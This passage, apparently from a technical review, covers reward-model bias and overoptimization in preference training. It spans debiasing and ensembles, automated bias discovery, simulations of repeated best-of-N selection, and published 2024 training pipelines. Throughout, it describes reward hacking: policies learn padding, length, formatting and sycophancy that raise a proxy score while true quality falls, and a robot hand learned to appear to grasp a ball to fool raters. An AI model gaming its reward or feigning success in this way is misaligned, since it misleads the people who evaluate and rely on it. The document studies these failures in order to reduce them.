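The correction for bold text needed an adjustment because fewer than 2% of responses contained any. Many training batches had none, which made the correlation meaningless, and correcting for bold initially cut accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2% or lower. The researchers then grouped the formatted pairs together and skipped the correlation term for batches without any. They didn't train a policy with the corrected model, so the evidence that less biased rankings produce a less biased policy comes from ODIN and RRM.

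Other methods edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of matched good and deceptive responses to find the internal directions linked to deceptive features, then removes those directions from the layer that computes the score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five stylistic biases, including length and the number of paragraphs, when the model scores a response. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that editing methods usually require the developer to specify the bias in advance.

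### Averaging several scoring models

An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, can reduce a bias that no one has identified when the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of five T5 models and used them to pick the best of several summaries. The average single model's picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

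Even the more varied ensemble kept the biases that its members shared. After a policy was trained against it with reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers to help requests contained lists. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained them, so checking the training data for an imbalance wouldn't have predicted this increase. Summaries also doubled in length.

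Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more models has limited value. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an independent part u. The error of the average of J models then has the variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the researchers' tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula implies that their errors had a correlation of about 0.56, so no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

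Comparing scores from several reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates lists by the same amount, they give the same scores that accurate models would give if lists really were that much better. A developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or a test with known answers, to tell which is the case.

Best-worst selection already removes many random errors, and an ensemble mostly removes more of these while leaving the errors its models share.

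The measured benefits of ensembles are modest. Afrin and Shihab used an ensemble of five models to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The ensemble chose correctly 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single model, but the policy was weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct. Their small test of DPO was inconclusive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble made the reward smoother during training, but accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising, as it did with a single evaluator.

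Reward models trained on different human data are less likely to share a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined a reward model biased towards the keyword "AI". In pairs with similar content, the model scored the response with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. The implicit reward of a DPO policy had nearly the same bias, at 74.4%, so training without a separate reward model offered little protection. Reward models from other developers more often gave the higher score to the response without the keyword.

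### Finding biases that nobody has named

These problems persist in better reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality models, including the state of the art, and found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases that earlier work had missed, towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of the answers. A simple correction worked for only some of the biases.

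*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. Given two responses and their scores, a language model proposes behaviours that might explain the difference. A second model adds each behaviour to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers use the results to train the first model to propose better explanations. Even after this training, fewer than half of the proposed behaviours passed both tests.

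Applied to 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the method found six behaviours that raised the score without improving the answer:

- repeating the same content at greater length
- using more formal or technical language
- restating details from the user's question
- mentioning related topics that the user didn't ask about
- using more forceful wording
- adding precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty

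Most of these behaviours would be hard to find by counting words or symbols. To correct for them, the researchers rewrote rejected responses to include them and retrained three reward models on the new pairs. As a control, they retrained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The main test was RewardHackBench, which *HARVE* introduced. It contains 1,203 pairs, each with one good response and one that only looks good.

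| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data added | Targeted data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data produced more than half of the improvement on this test. On JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, the targeted data mattered more. FsfairX's score rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary data and to 70.4% with targeted data.

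Sycophancy was an exception to the general improvement. Training on ordinary preference data lowered all three models' scores on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench by 2 to 5 points. Training on targeted data raised the scores of FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B above their starting levels, but left the Skywork model 2 points below its starting level. The drops are small for a test of this size, but they fit Shapira and colleagues' account that human comparisons can train a reward model to favour agreement. The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a policy on the corrected rankings.

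## Simulations of repeated ranking with a known true reward

When a fixed scoring model ranks a policy's responses round after round, the policy usually improves at first. If the scoring model has consistent errors, true quality can then fall while the score keeps rising. Simulations can show this directly because researchers define true quality in advance. In these simulations, fresh labels from the true reward reduce the decline.

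### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting a reward model play the part of the raters. Their design has three steps:

1. A large reward model, the gold model, compares pairs of the policy's responses. Its score counts as the truth.
2. A second reward model learns from those comparisons and becomes the scoring model.
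3. The researchers optimize against the scoring model and track both scores.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the scoring models had between 3 million and 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually choose a much larger gold model to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had gone by the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's responses. For best-of-N selection it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.19 at N = 2, 0.81 at N = 5 and 3.2 at N = 64. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward was close to

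d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the scoring model's size and training data. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the scoring model's own score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with N up to 60,000.

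The random errors of the bell-curve model can't produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the scoring model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scoring model may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

The height of the peak depends on the number of gold comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs and trained scoring models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each scoring model, they found the highest gold reward across values of N up to 8,192. This maximum reward grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons added a little less than the one before. For the smallest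 scoring model, a formula with log M fitted almost as well, but both formulas imply slow growth.

They also prove a limit on the gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the spread of gold rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. The limit applies to any policy that learns about the gold reward only from the M comparisons, however it uses them. Ranking more samples with a scoring model doesn't raise M.

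The proof assumes that knowing the reward of one response doesn't help predict the reward of another. A policy can then do better than average only by choosing among the responses in the comparisons, which number at most 2M. Real reward models generalize from one text to similar ones, so the exact limit doesn't apply to them. The slow growth still appeared in the experiment, which used real models and unseen prompts.

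### Overoptimization in DPO

Too much optimization can make a policy worse in DPO as well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and the SLiC loss, each with seven values of β, and treated win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward.

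Win rates rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference increased. With a weak penalty on this divergence, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly overoptimized when trained with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

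Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to responses that are absent from the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares the first two twice, with each winning once. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy treats those two responses equally. A policy that gives each of them half of the probability therefore has the same loss as one that gives nearly all of it to the third response and splits the rest equally between the first two.

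These runs used a fixed set of human pairs, so they don't show how quickly training on ranked samples leads to overoptimization. Iterative DPO has some protection that these runs lacked, because if probability moves to unfamiliar text, the next round will sample that text and the scoring model can rank it low. This only works if the scoring model gives bad text low scores.

### Five rounds of best-of-2 selection

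A small example shows how a scoring model that is mostly right can still make a policy worse. Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer:

- Brief and accurate answers have a gold reward of 1 and get 0.8 from the scoring model.
- Padded but accurate answers have a gold reward of 0.5 and get 1 from the scoring model.
- Wrong answers get 0 from both.

In this simulation, the reward model's only mistake is ranking padded answers above brief ones. In each round, the policy writes two answers, the reward model picks the one it scores higher, and the next policy learns to reproduce the picks exactly. A padded answer is picked whenever at least one of the two is padded, so if the share of padded answers is b, the next share is 1 − (1 − b)². A wrong answer is picked only when both are wrong, so if the share of wrong answers is w, the next share is w².

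| Round | Brief | Padded | Wrong | Average score | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.580 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 72% | 19% | 9% | 0.766 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 65% | 34% | 1% | 0.862 | 0.820 |
| 3 | 43% | 57% | 0% | 0.914 | 0.715 |
| 4 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0.963 | 0.593 |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0.993 | 0.517 |

The first round helps because the scoring model correctly gives low scores to wrong answers, so selection removes most of them. Once few wrong answers remain, selection mostly replaces brief answers with padded ones. By round 4, the policy is worse than at the start, although its score has risen every round.

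Small candidate sets don't prevent this, because selection compounds over repeated rounds. *BOND* (2024), which trains policies to imitate best-of-N selection, notes that applying best-of-N to a best-of-N policy is equivalent to best-of-N² from the original policy. Five rounds of best-of-2 therefore equal one round of best-of-32, and the share of padded answers is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. Three rounds with five samples each would equal best-of-125. Compounding may also help explain why three rounds of DPO spread bold text much further than one pass did.

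Real training is less efficient than the example. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) reports a small DPO experiment in which quality, as measured by a separate reward model, improved about half as much as it would have with ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence.

### What repeated selection converges to

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a less strict form of selection. In each round, a model produces K samples, and one of them wins with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model trains only on the winners. If p(x) is the current probability of an output x, its next probability is p(x) · H(x), with

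H(x) = the average of K e^(r(x)) / ( e^(r(x)) + the sum of e^r over K − 1 other samples ).

For K = 2, H(x) is twice the average Bradley-Terry probability that x beats another sample. An output becomes more common if it wins more than half of its comparisons and rarer if it wins less than half.

They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^(r*),

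where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. The average can't rise above e^(r*), so the increases have to shrink towards zero, and the variance has to shrink with them. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the highest reward, only those outputs remain in the limit, in their original proportions. In the example, that leaves only padded answers. If 7% of the original answers were padded in one style and 3% in another, and both styles scored exactly the same, the final mix would be 70% and 30%.

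Diversity therefore falls even when training reproduces the selected data perfectly. Even a tiny difference in reward eventually eliminates the lower-scoring output. The theorem doesn't cover DPO, which also trains on the losing responses.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and selected 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate the images within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. Although this reward didn't target any one class, the proportions of the ten classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

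A later human choice may not undo the scoring model's selection. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to two selectors, a developer who filters the training data and a public that chooses among the resulting outputs. If their favourite outputs overlap, only the shared favourites remain. Otherwise, the developer's favourites remain, and the public can only choose among those.

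Mixing in reference data at every step, either real examples or samples from the first model, limits the drift. Let λ be the ratio of selected to reference data. Ferbach and colleagues show that if λ < 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). With K = 2 and two reference items for each selected one (λ = 1/2), the limit is 0.69. When they used λ = 1/2 on CIFAR-10 with the confidence reward, the classes stayed roughly equal in size and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

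With the same mixture, the three-answer example would settle at 61% brief, 17% padded and 22% wrong answers. The average gold reward would be 0.70, above the starting 0.65 but well below the peak of 0.82. The reference data limit the padding but keep reintroducing wrong answers, and they don't correct the scoring model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect an image generator from deliberately harmful selection.

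### Frozen, self-trained and refreshed scoring models

A frozen scoring model can supply useful information for several rounds, but it can't correct its own consistent errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar case in linear regression, where a verifier has a slightly wrong estimate of the true parameters and rejects synthetic data that don't fit it. Filtering improves the model at first by reducing random error, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's estimate instead of the true parameters. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. By analogy, a larger N would make the trained model shift faster towards the responses the scoring model rates highest.

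The early gains can be large when the verifier was trained on more data than the generator. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and a verifier on 60,000, then retrained the generator for 40 rounds on the images the verifier rated highest. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the generator's best score was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 digits. Without filtering, quality fell sharply. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

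Even a weak verifier can be useful for one round. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested selection on arithmetic problems, with verifiers scored on a scale where random selection is 0.5 and perfect verification is 1. A model trained on the selected data surpassed the generator once the verifier's score reached about 0.6.

Retraining the scoring model on its own labels wouldn't help in the three-answer example. The model would label padded answers as better than brief ones, and a new model that learned these labels correctly would produce the same table. In practice, self-training can smooth out random errors or adapt the model to the policy's new responses, as iterated West-of-N did. But by the data processing inequality, the labels can't contain new information about the gold reward.

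In a related test with gold labels, Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model four times on the same comparisons instead of once didn't change the gold reward. Training it once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially.

Fresh gold labels can correct the mistake. Suppose the gold model compares some brief and padded answers after round 2 of the example, and a new scoring model learns to rank them correctly. The average gold reward then rises to 0.94 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4, instead of falling to 0.72 and 0.59.

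Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated this kind of refresh in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, scoring models with 70 or 160 million, and a policy with 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. They then trained a new scoring model on these labels, followed by the policy with PPO. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds.

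In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences when the policy had restarted from its first version. The researchers compared three ways of using the accumulated labels:

- **Pooling all the labels** gave the highest gold reward, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.
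- **Sampling from every round**, with the total held constant, did slightly better than using only the latest labels.
- **Using only the latest labels** still gave a large improvement over the first round.

By round 4, the pooled dataset was four times as large as the others, so its advantage may come just from having more labels. The result for the latest labels is better evidence on whether fresh labels help, because the scoring models in rounds 1 and 4 each learned from 1,000 comparisons and the policy started from the same point both times. The main difference was that a more optimized policy had written the responses for round 4. Gold labels on those responses were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the first policy's responses.

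Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data when the models had 70 million parameters. When they had 160 million, averaging their scores or using the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. Most methods improved less after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every setup.

Theory also predicts diminishing returns from refreshing the labels. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds with fresh labels would add βd log k to the gold reward. For the same total distance d, going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. It also implies that refreshing doesn't reduce the loss from random errors, which α already includes.

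Wolf and colleagues didn't test a scoring model that was frozen for all four rounds or retrained on its own labels. They also trained on pairs of samples with PPO, so the details could differ for best-worst selection with DPO.

### Restarting the policy

A better scoring model may not fix a policy that has already overoptimized. Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round from the first policy, from the latest policy, and from a point partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. Restarting from the first policy was the most reliable. When training continued from the latest policy, the policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between led to steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

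In the three-answer example, recovery is slow because selection can increase only what the policy still produces, and earlier rounds have made the best answers rare. Suppose the scoring model learns the right order only after round 5, when 3% of answers are brief. One more round of best-of-2 selection from that policy raises the share of brief answers to 7% and the average gold reward to 0.53. Five rounds from the round-5 policy would raise the gold reward to 0.84, while one round from the original policy with the same corrected scoring model gives 0.88. But restarting also discards the useful changes from earlier rounds.

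Continuing from the latest policy can also make traits build up in iterative DPO. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct over repeated rounds to show particular traits, such as misanthropy. Traits could grow stronger when each round continued from the previous model, but not when each round restarted from the first model. The rejected responses came from an earlier model rather than a scoring model's ranking, so traits can build up without a biased scorer. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points to the changing reference policy as one cause, since a policy distorted by bad labels can become the next round's reference.

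### What a gold model leaves out

The simulations measure the gap between a scoring model and a gold model, but real pipelines also have a gap between the labels and what people want. Human raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. The simulations can't detect this kind of error because they treat the gold model's labels as correct.

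They also warn that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. A bias that the gold and scoring models share would then go unnoticed, as does a bias shared by all the models in an ensemble. The gold model may also become unreliable on very unusual text, which a heavily optimized policy tends to produce.

A single gold score can't represent lasting disagreement between groups of people, such as when some readers want short answers and others want long ones. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the gold reward still grew slowly with the number of comparisons. But random noise differs from this kind of disagreement.

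Choi and colleagues use repeated human ratings instead of a gold model. From a few rated items, they estimate how human-rated quality will change as selection by a given score becomes stronger:

gain ≈ A√K + BK,

where K is the KL divergence. A measures how well the score agrees with the ratings, and a negative B means that the gains begin to level off. The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N selection. On held-out ratings of summaries, translations and stories, it predicted gains better than A alone did. The tests went up to a KL divergence of only 0.10, however, and even best-of-2 selection reaches 0.19.

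## What published training pipelines report

Developers used reward-model rankings to train many models released in 2024, from small 7-billion-parameter demonstrations to NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. Their reports show large gains on chat benchmarks, but several also show longer answers or weaker mathematical performance after training. The larger developers usually combined the rankings with human labels, checkable answers or changes to the loss.

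### Seven pipelines from 2024

Open projects settled on pairing the best and worst of the sampled responses to each prompt. The data company Snorkel AI released Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, a model trained on such pairs in three rounds. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used the same selection rule in *SimPO*, but for only one round. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Magpie* to prompts written by a language model, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a full iterative version in *RLHF Workflow*, with code and data.

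Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describe similar steps.

| Pipeline | Responses per prompt | Scoring model | Kept | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel | 5 | PairRM | Best and worst | 3 |
| SimPO | 5 | PairRM, later ArmoRM | Best and worst | 1 |
| Magpie | 5 | ArmoRM | Best and worst | 1 |
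| RLHF Workflow | 8 or 16 | Own, trained on public comparisons | Best and worst | 3 |
| Yi-Lightning | 16 | Own | One pair | 2 |
| Qwen2 | Not stated | Own | Best and worst | Not stated |
| Nemotron-4 | Not stated | Own | Pairs with a good chosen response | 3 |

Dong and colleagues give N as 8 in one passage and 16 in another. None of the seven reports describes people labelling new responses between rounds. Dong and colleagues considered fresh human feedback unaffordable for open projects. Xiao and colleagues link the recipe's popularity to the growing supply of good public reward models.

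Meng and colleagues also released their ArmoRM-ranked responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and other researchers reused them. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version with 60,000 prompts and five responses to each. It reports leaving these data out of some experiments because they were noisier than the original UltraFeedback.

### Gains on chat benchmarks

Snorkel's model won 30.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.4%. For the starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues measured a raw win rate of 14.7% and a length-controlled rate of 17.1%. Training added about 15 points to the raw win rate but only about 9 to the length-controlled rate. PairRM, the scoring model, has 0.4 billion parameters, so a very small scoring model can improve a much larger policy on this benchmark.

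A better scoring model helped more. Meng and colleagues first ranked their Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples with PairRM, then ranked them again with ArmoRM:

| Loss | PairRM, length-controlled win rate | ArmoRM, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% |

Changing the scoring model added 8 to 9 points, while changing the loss from DPO to SimPO added 4 to 6. The comparison is useful because the policy and the source of the responses stayed the same, although Meng and colleagues also changed SimPO's settings. Part of the gain may reflect shared biases, since ArmoRM and the GPT-4 judge both strongly favour bold text.

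In Magpie, a language model received only the marker that opens a user's message and wrote a plausible request to follow it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-3-8B model on such requests and their answers, then trained it with DPO on about 100,000 pairs of best and worst responses. With responses from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.1% to 50.1%. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9%.

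The prompts and responses came from finished models rather than the policy in training, so this was partly distillation. But the size of those models was not the main factor. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied the data instead, the final win rate was 45.5% and the Arena-Hard score was almost unchanged.

Dong and colleagues started with a Llama-3-8B model they had fine-tuned themselves. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.2% to 22.5% with ordinary DPO, and to 31.3% with three rounds of ranking. Three rounds of ranking also gave better results than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. This agrees with the controlled experiments on fresh samples, but the two runs also used different data, so the number of rounds may not explain the whole difference.

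In mid-2024, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by a researcher who trains open models, observed that online DPO had not yet produced "meaningfully better models", despite many recommendations to use it.

### Longer answers

The reward model in *RLHF Workflow* had only a slight preference for longer responses. Dong and colleagues sampled several responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the correlation between score and length within each prompt averaged 0.06. Yet after three rounds the policy's answers were much longer than the starting model's, which supports the earlier calculation that a small bias can grow under repeated selection.

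To counter a bias toward longer responses, one published pipeline subtracted 0.001 points from a response's score for every character. A response 1,000 characters longer than another therefore had to score one point higher before the penalty to tie with it.

| Scoring model | Average length | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 656 | 31.3% | 29.1% | 80.7% |
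| Own, with length penalty | 382 | 38.1% | 22.1% | 78.8% |
| UltraRM-13B | 745 | 20.7% | 24.3% | 78.9% |

The penalty cut the average length by 42%. It improved the result on the benchmark that adjusted for length but worsened it on Arena-Hard, which didn't.

Scores from UltraRM-13B, an older public reward model, correlated more strongly with length (0.19), and training on its rankings led to the longest answers. Dong and colleagues also noticed that the policy reached a lower training loss on these rankings. They suggest UltraRM's preferences were more consistent and easier to learn, so a low training loss can be a sign of a crude scoring model rather than good data.

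In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of training without a length penalty made a 7-billion-parameter model's answers almost three times as long as GPT-4's, with pointless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. Training repeatedly on the first round's pairs brought no significant improvement after one pass, so both the continued gains and the growth in length came from new samples.

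A single round of training seems much less likely to make responses longer. After one pass on ArmoRM's rankings, Meng and colleagues' DPO model wrote answers about 4% longer than the starting model's, and their SimPO model wrote slightly shorter ones. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token instead of the sum, which removes one incentive to lengthen it.

### Weaker mathematics

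After releasing their Llama-3 models, Meng and colleagues heard from many users that the models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. They retrained on the same kind of data with different learning rates, which set the size of each update:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
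| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 10 × 10⁻⁷ (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from the middle setting added 9 points on the chat benchmark but lowered the mathematics score by almost 20. The rankings alone didn't cause the loss, because the same recipe did little harm at a lower learning rate and left Gemma-2-9B's mathematics intact at every rate that Meng and colleagues tried.

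Adding a loss term that trains the policy to imitate the chosen responses also limited the drop in math performance. On a different version of the school problems, it raised the SimPO model's score from 55.7% to 64.1%, compared with 68.7% for the starting model. But the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%.

Dong and colleagues saw no such loss. Their policy's score on GSM8K rose from 74.2% to 80.7%, perhaps because their prompts included reasoning problems and their starting model had received less training. Another version scored 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 31.3%, but its results on academic tests dropped significantly. They chose the more balanced model after people checked its answers to randomly selected prompts.

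Xu and colleagues also report that models trained on Magpie data are weak at mathematics. However, their detailed results come from models that had not yet undergone DPO, and they attribute the weakness to the small share of reasoning problems among the prompts. Adding 150,000 tasks in mathematics, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score from 47.9% to 63.1%.

### What larger developers added

Meta used reward models to select responses before best-worst pairs became common. For *Llama 2* (2023), it sampled several responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the policy to reproduce it. This method is called rejection sampling, and its training data includes no rejected responses. Meta sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the selected responses.

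Meta combined this selection with new human labels, training better reward models as annotators delivered new batches of comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training with new human annotations in each. Meta used some of these comparisons both to train the reward model and directly in DPO. Unlike the seven pipelines in the table, Meta's therefore had the refresh that reduced overoptimization in the simulations. Meta did not train a version without the new labels for comparison, so how much they contributed to Llama 3 is unknown.

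For tool use, such as running code or searching the web, Meta dropped rejection sampling because it brought no gains on the company's benchmarks. Annotators instead compared two versions of each message the model produced, and rewrote one if both had major problems. As the model improved, the annotators moved on to longer and harder tasks.

In Alibaba's first stage of DPO, part of the data came from annotators who ranked responses from Qwen models of several sizes. The second stage was iterative DPO on best-worst pairs. Alibaba also used an optimizer intended to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that preference training can cause. Yi-Lightning's training followed the same order, with one stage of DPO on a fixed dataset and then two rounds on ranked samples.

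NVIDIA relied most heavily on synthetic data. It used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half of them for the reward model, and more than 98% of its fine-tuning and preference data was synthetic. The reward model rated five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. NVIDIA found that separate ratings made the model less likely to rate an answer as helpful just because it was long. The reward model ranked the responses for most of the preference data, which consisted of 160,000 examples for DPO and 300,000 for the next stage.

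When NVIDIA trained with DPO, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable, even when the chosen ones were good. Higher MT-Bench scores also usually came with lower scores on general knowledge. To address these problems, NVIDIA added an imitation term to the loss and discarded examples whose chosen response got a low score from the reward model.

It then switched to a loss that uses the size of the score gap. Let Δ be the reward model's gap between the two responses and Δ̂ the policy's own gap, measured by the DPO reward. With p = σ(Δ) and q = σ(Δ̂), the loss is

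p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the two gaps are equal. In the autumn-leaves example, the scoring model puts C ahead of D by 0.1. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing the two apart, while this loss stops when the policy's gap is also 0.1. NVIDIA made this change because DPO caused the policy to "unlearn" rejected responses that were nearly as good as the chosen ones. The change helps with near-ties, but if the scoring model confidently puts the wrong response ahead by 3, the policy still learns that gap.

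A single round with this loss improved results on every task NVIDIA measured, and the model kept improving over three rounds. NVIDIA also observed that the finished model surpassed Mixtral, which had generated its first training data. But the new base model was already better than Mixtral's, so this doesn't show that synthetic data can make a model better than its teacher without better pretraining.

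### Where other labels have replaced the score

When Alibaba and NVIDIA could check answers, they did so instead of ranking them with a reward model. For mathematics, both companies paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Alibaba ran code against test cases, and both used short programs to check whether responses followed instructions such as a length limit. For safety and values, Alibaba had a language model write responses that followed or violated a set of written principles, so each response's label was known before any scoring.

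The division is consistent with RewardBench 2, which later found that the leading reward model scored lowest on precise instructions and mathematics. This leaves a reward model with the prompts it handles best and open-ended prompts that have no answer to check.

The choice between a reward model and a language-model judge was less clear. NVIDIA started with a judge, which compared each pair twice with the order swapped, and kept only consistent verdicts. It then switched to its reward model because the reward model was right on 87% of the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, against 54% for the judge. The gap depended on the judge, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81% on the same comparisons in NVIDIA's table. Interconnects reported the same advantage for reward models in mid-2024. It also noted the practical advantage that a reward model scores a response with a single output, while a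 judge has to write out a verdict.

By 2026, judges with written criteria scored nearly as high as the leading reward model on RewardBench 2, and language models were helping to label the training data for reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2.

The LLM-jp-4 report shows that best-worst selection, a form of ranking by score, was still in use in 2026, but it does not show how common the method is among the largest developers. Lambert notes that even basic choices, such as which prompts to sample from and how to select the reward model, are poorly documented.

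### How much weight the reports can bear

A released model is good evidence that a method can work at scale. Seven pipelines with different policies, scoring models and numbers of rounds all produced models that their developers thought worth publishing, so the laboratory results are unlikely to depend on one particular set-up. But developers have little reason to publish failed runs, and when a model improves after six changes, readers can't tell which change was responsible.

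Benchmark results are also uncertain because they depend on the judge and its settings. Snorkel AI warned that the GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval 2 favours long answers, that PairRM might too, and that this could have contributed to the model's high rank. Dong and colleagues' final model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% with one judge configuration and 37.2% with another that agrees better with human raters. That difference is two thirds as large as the gain they report from using iterative instead of ordinary DPO.

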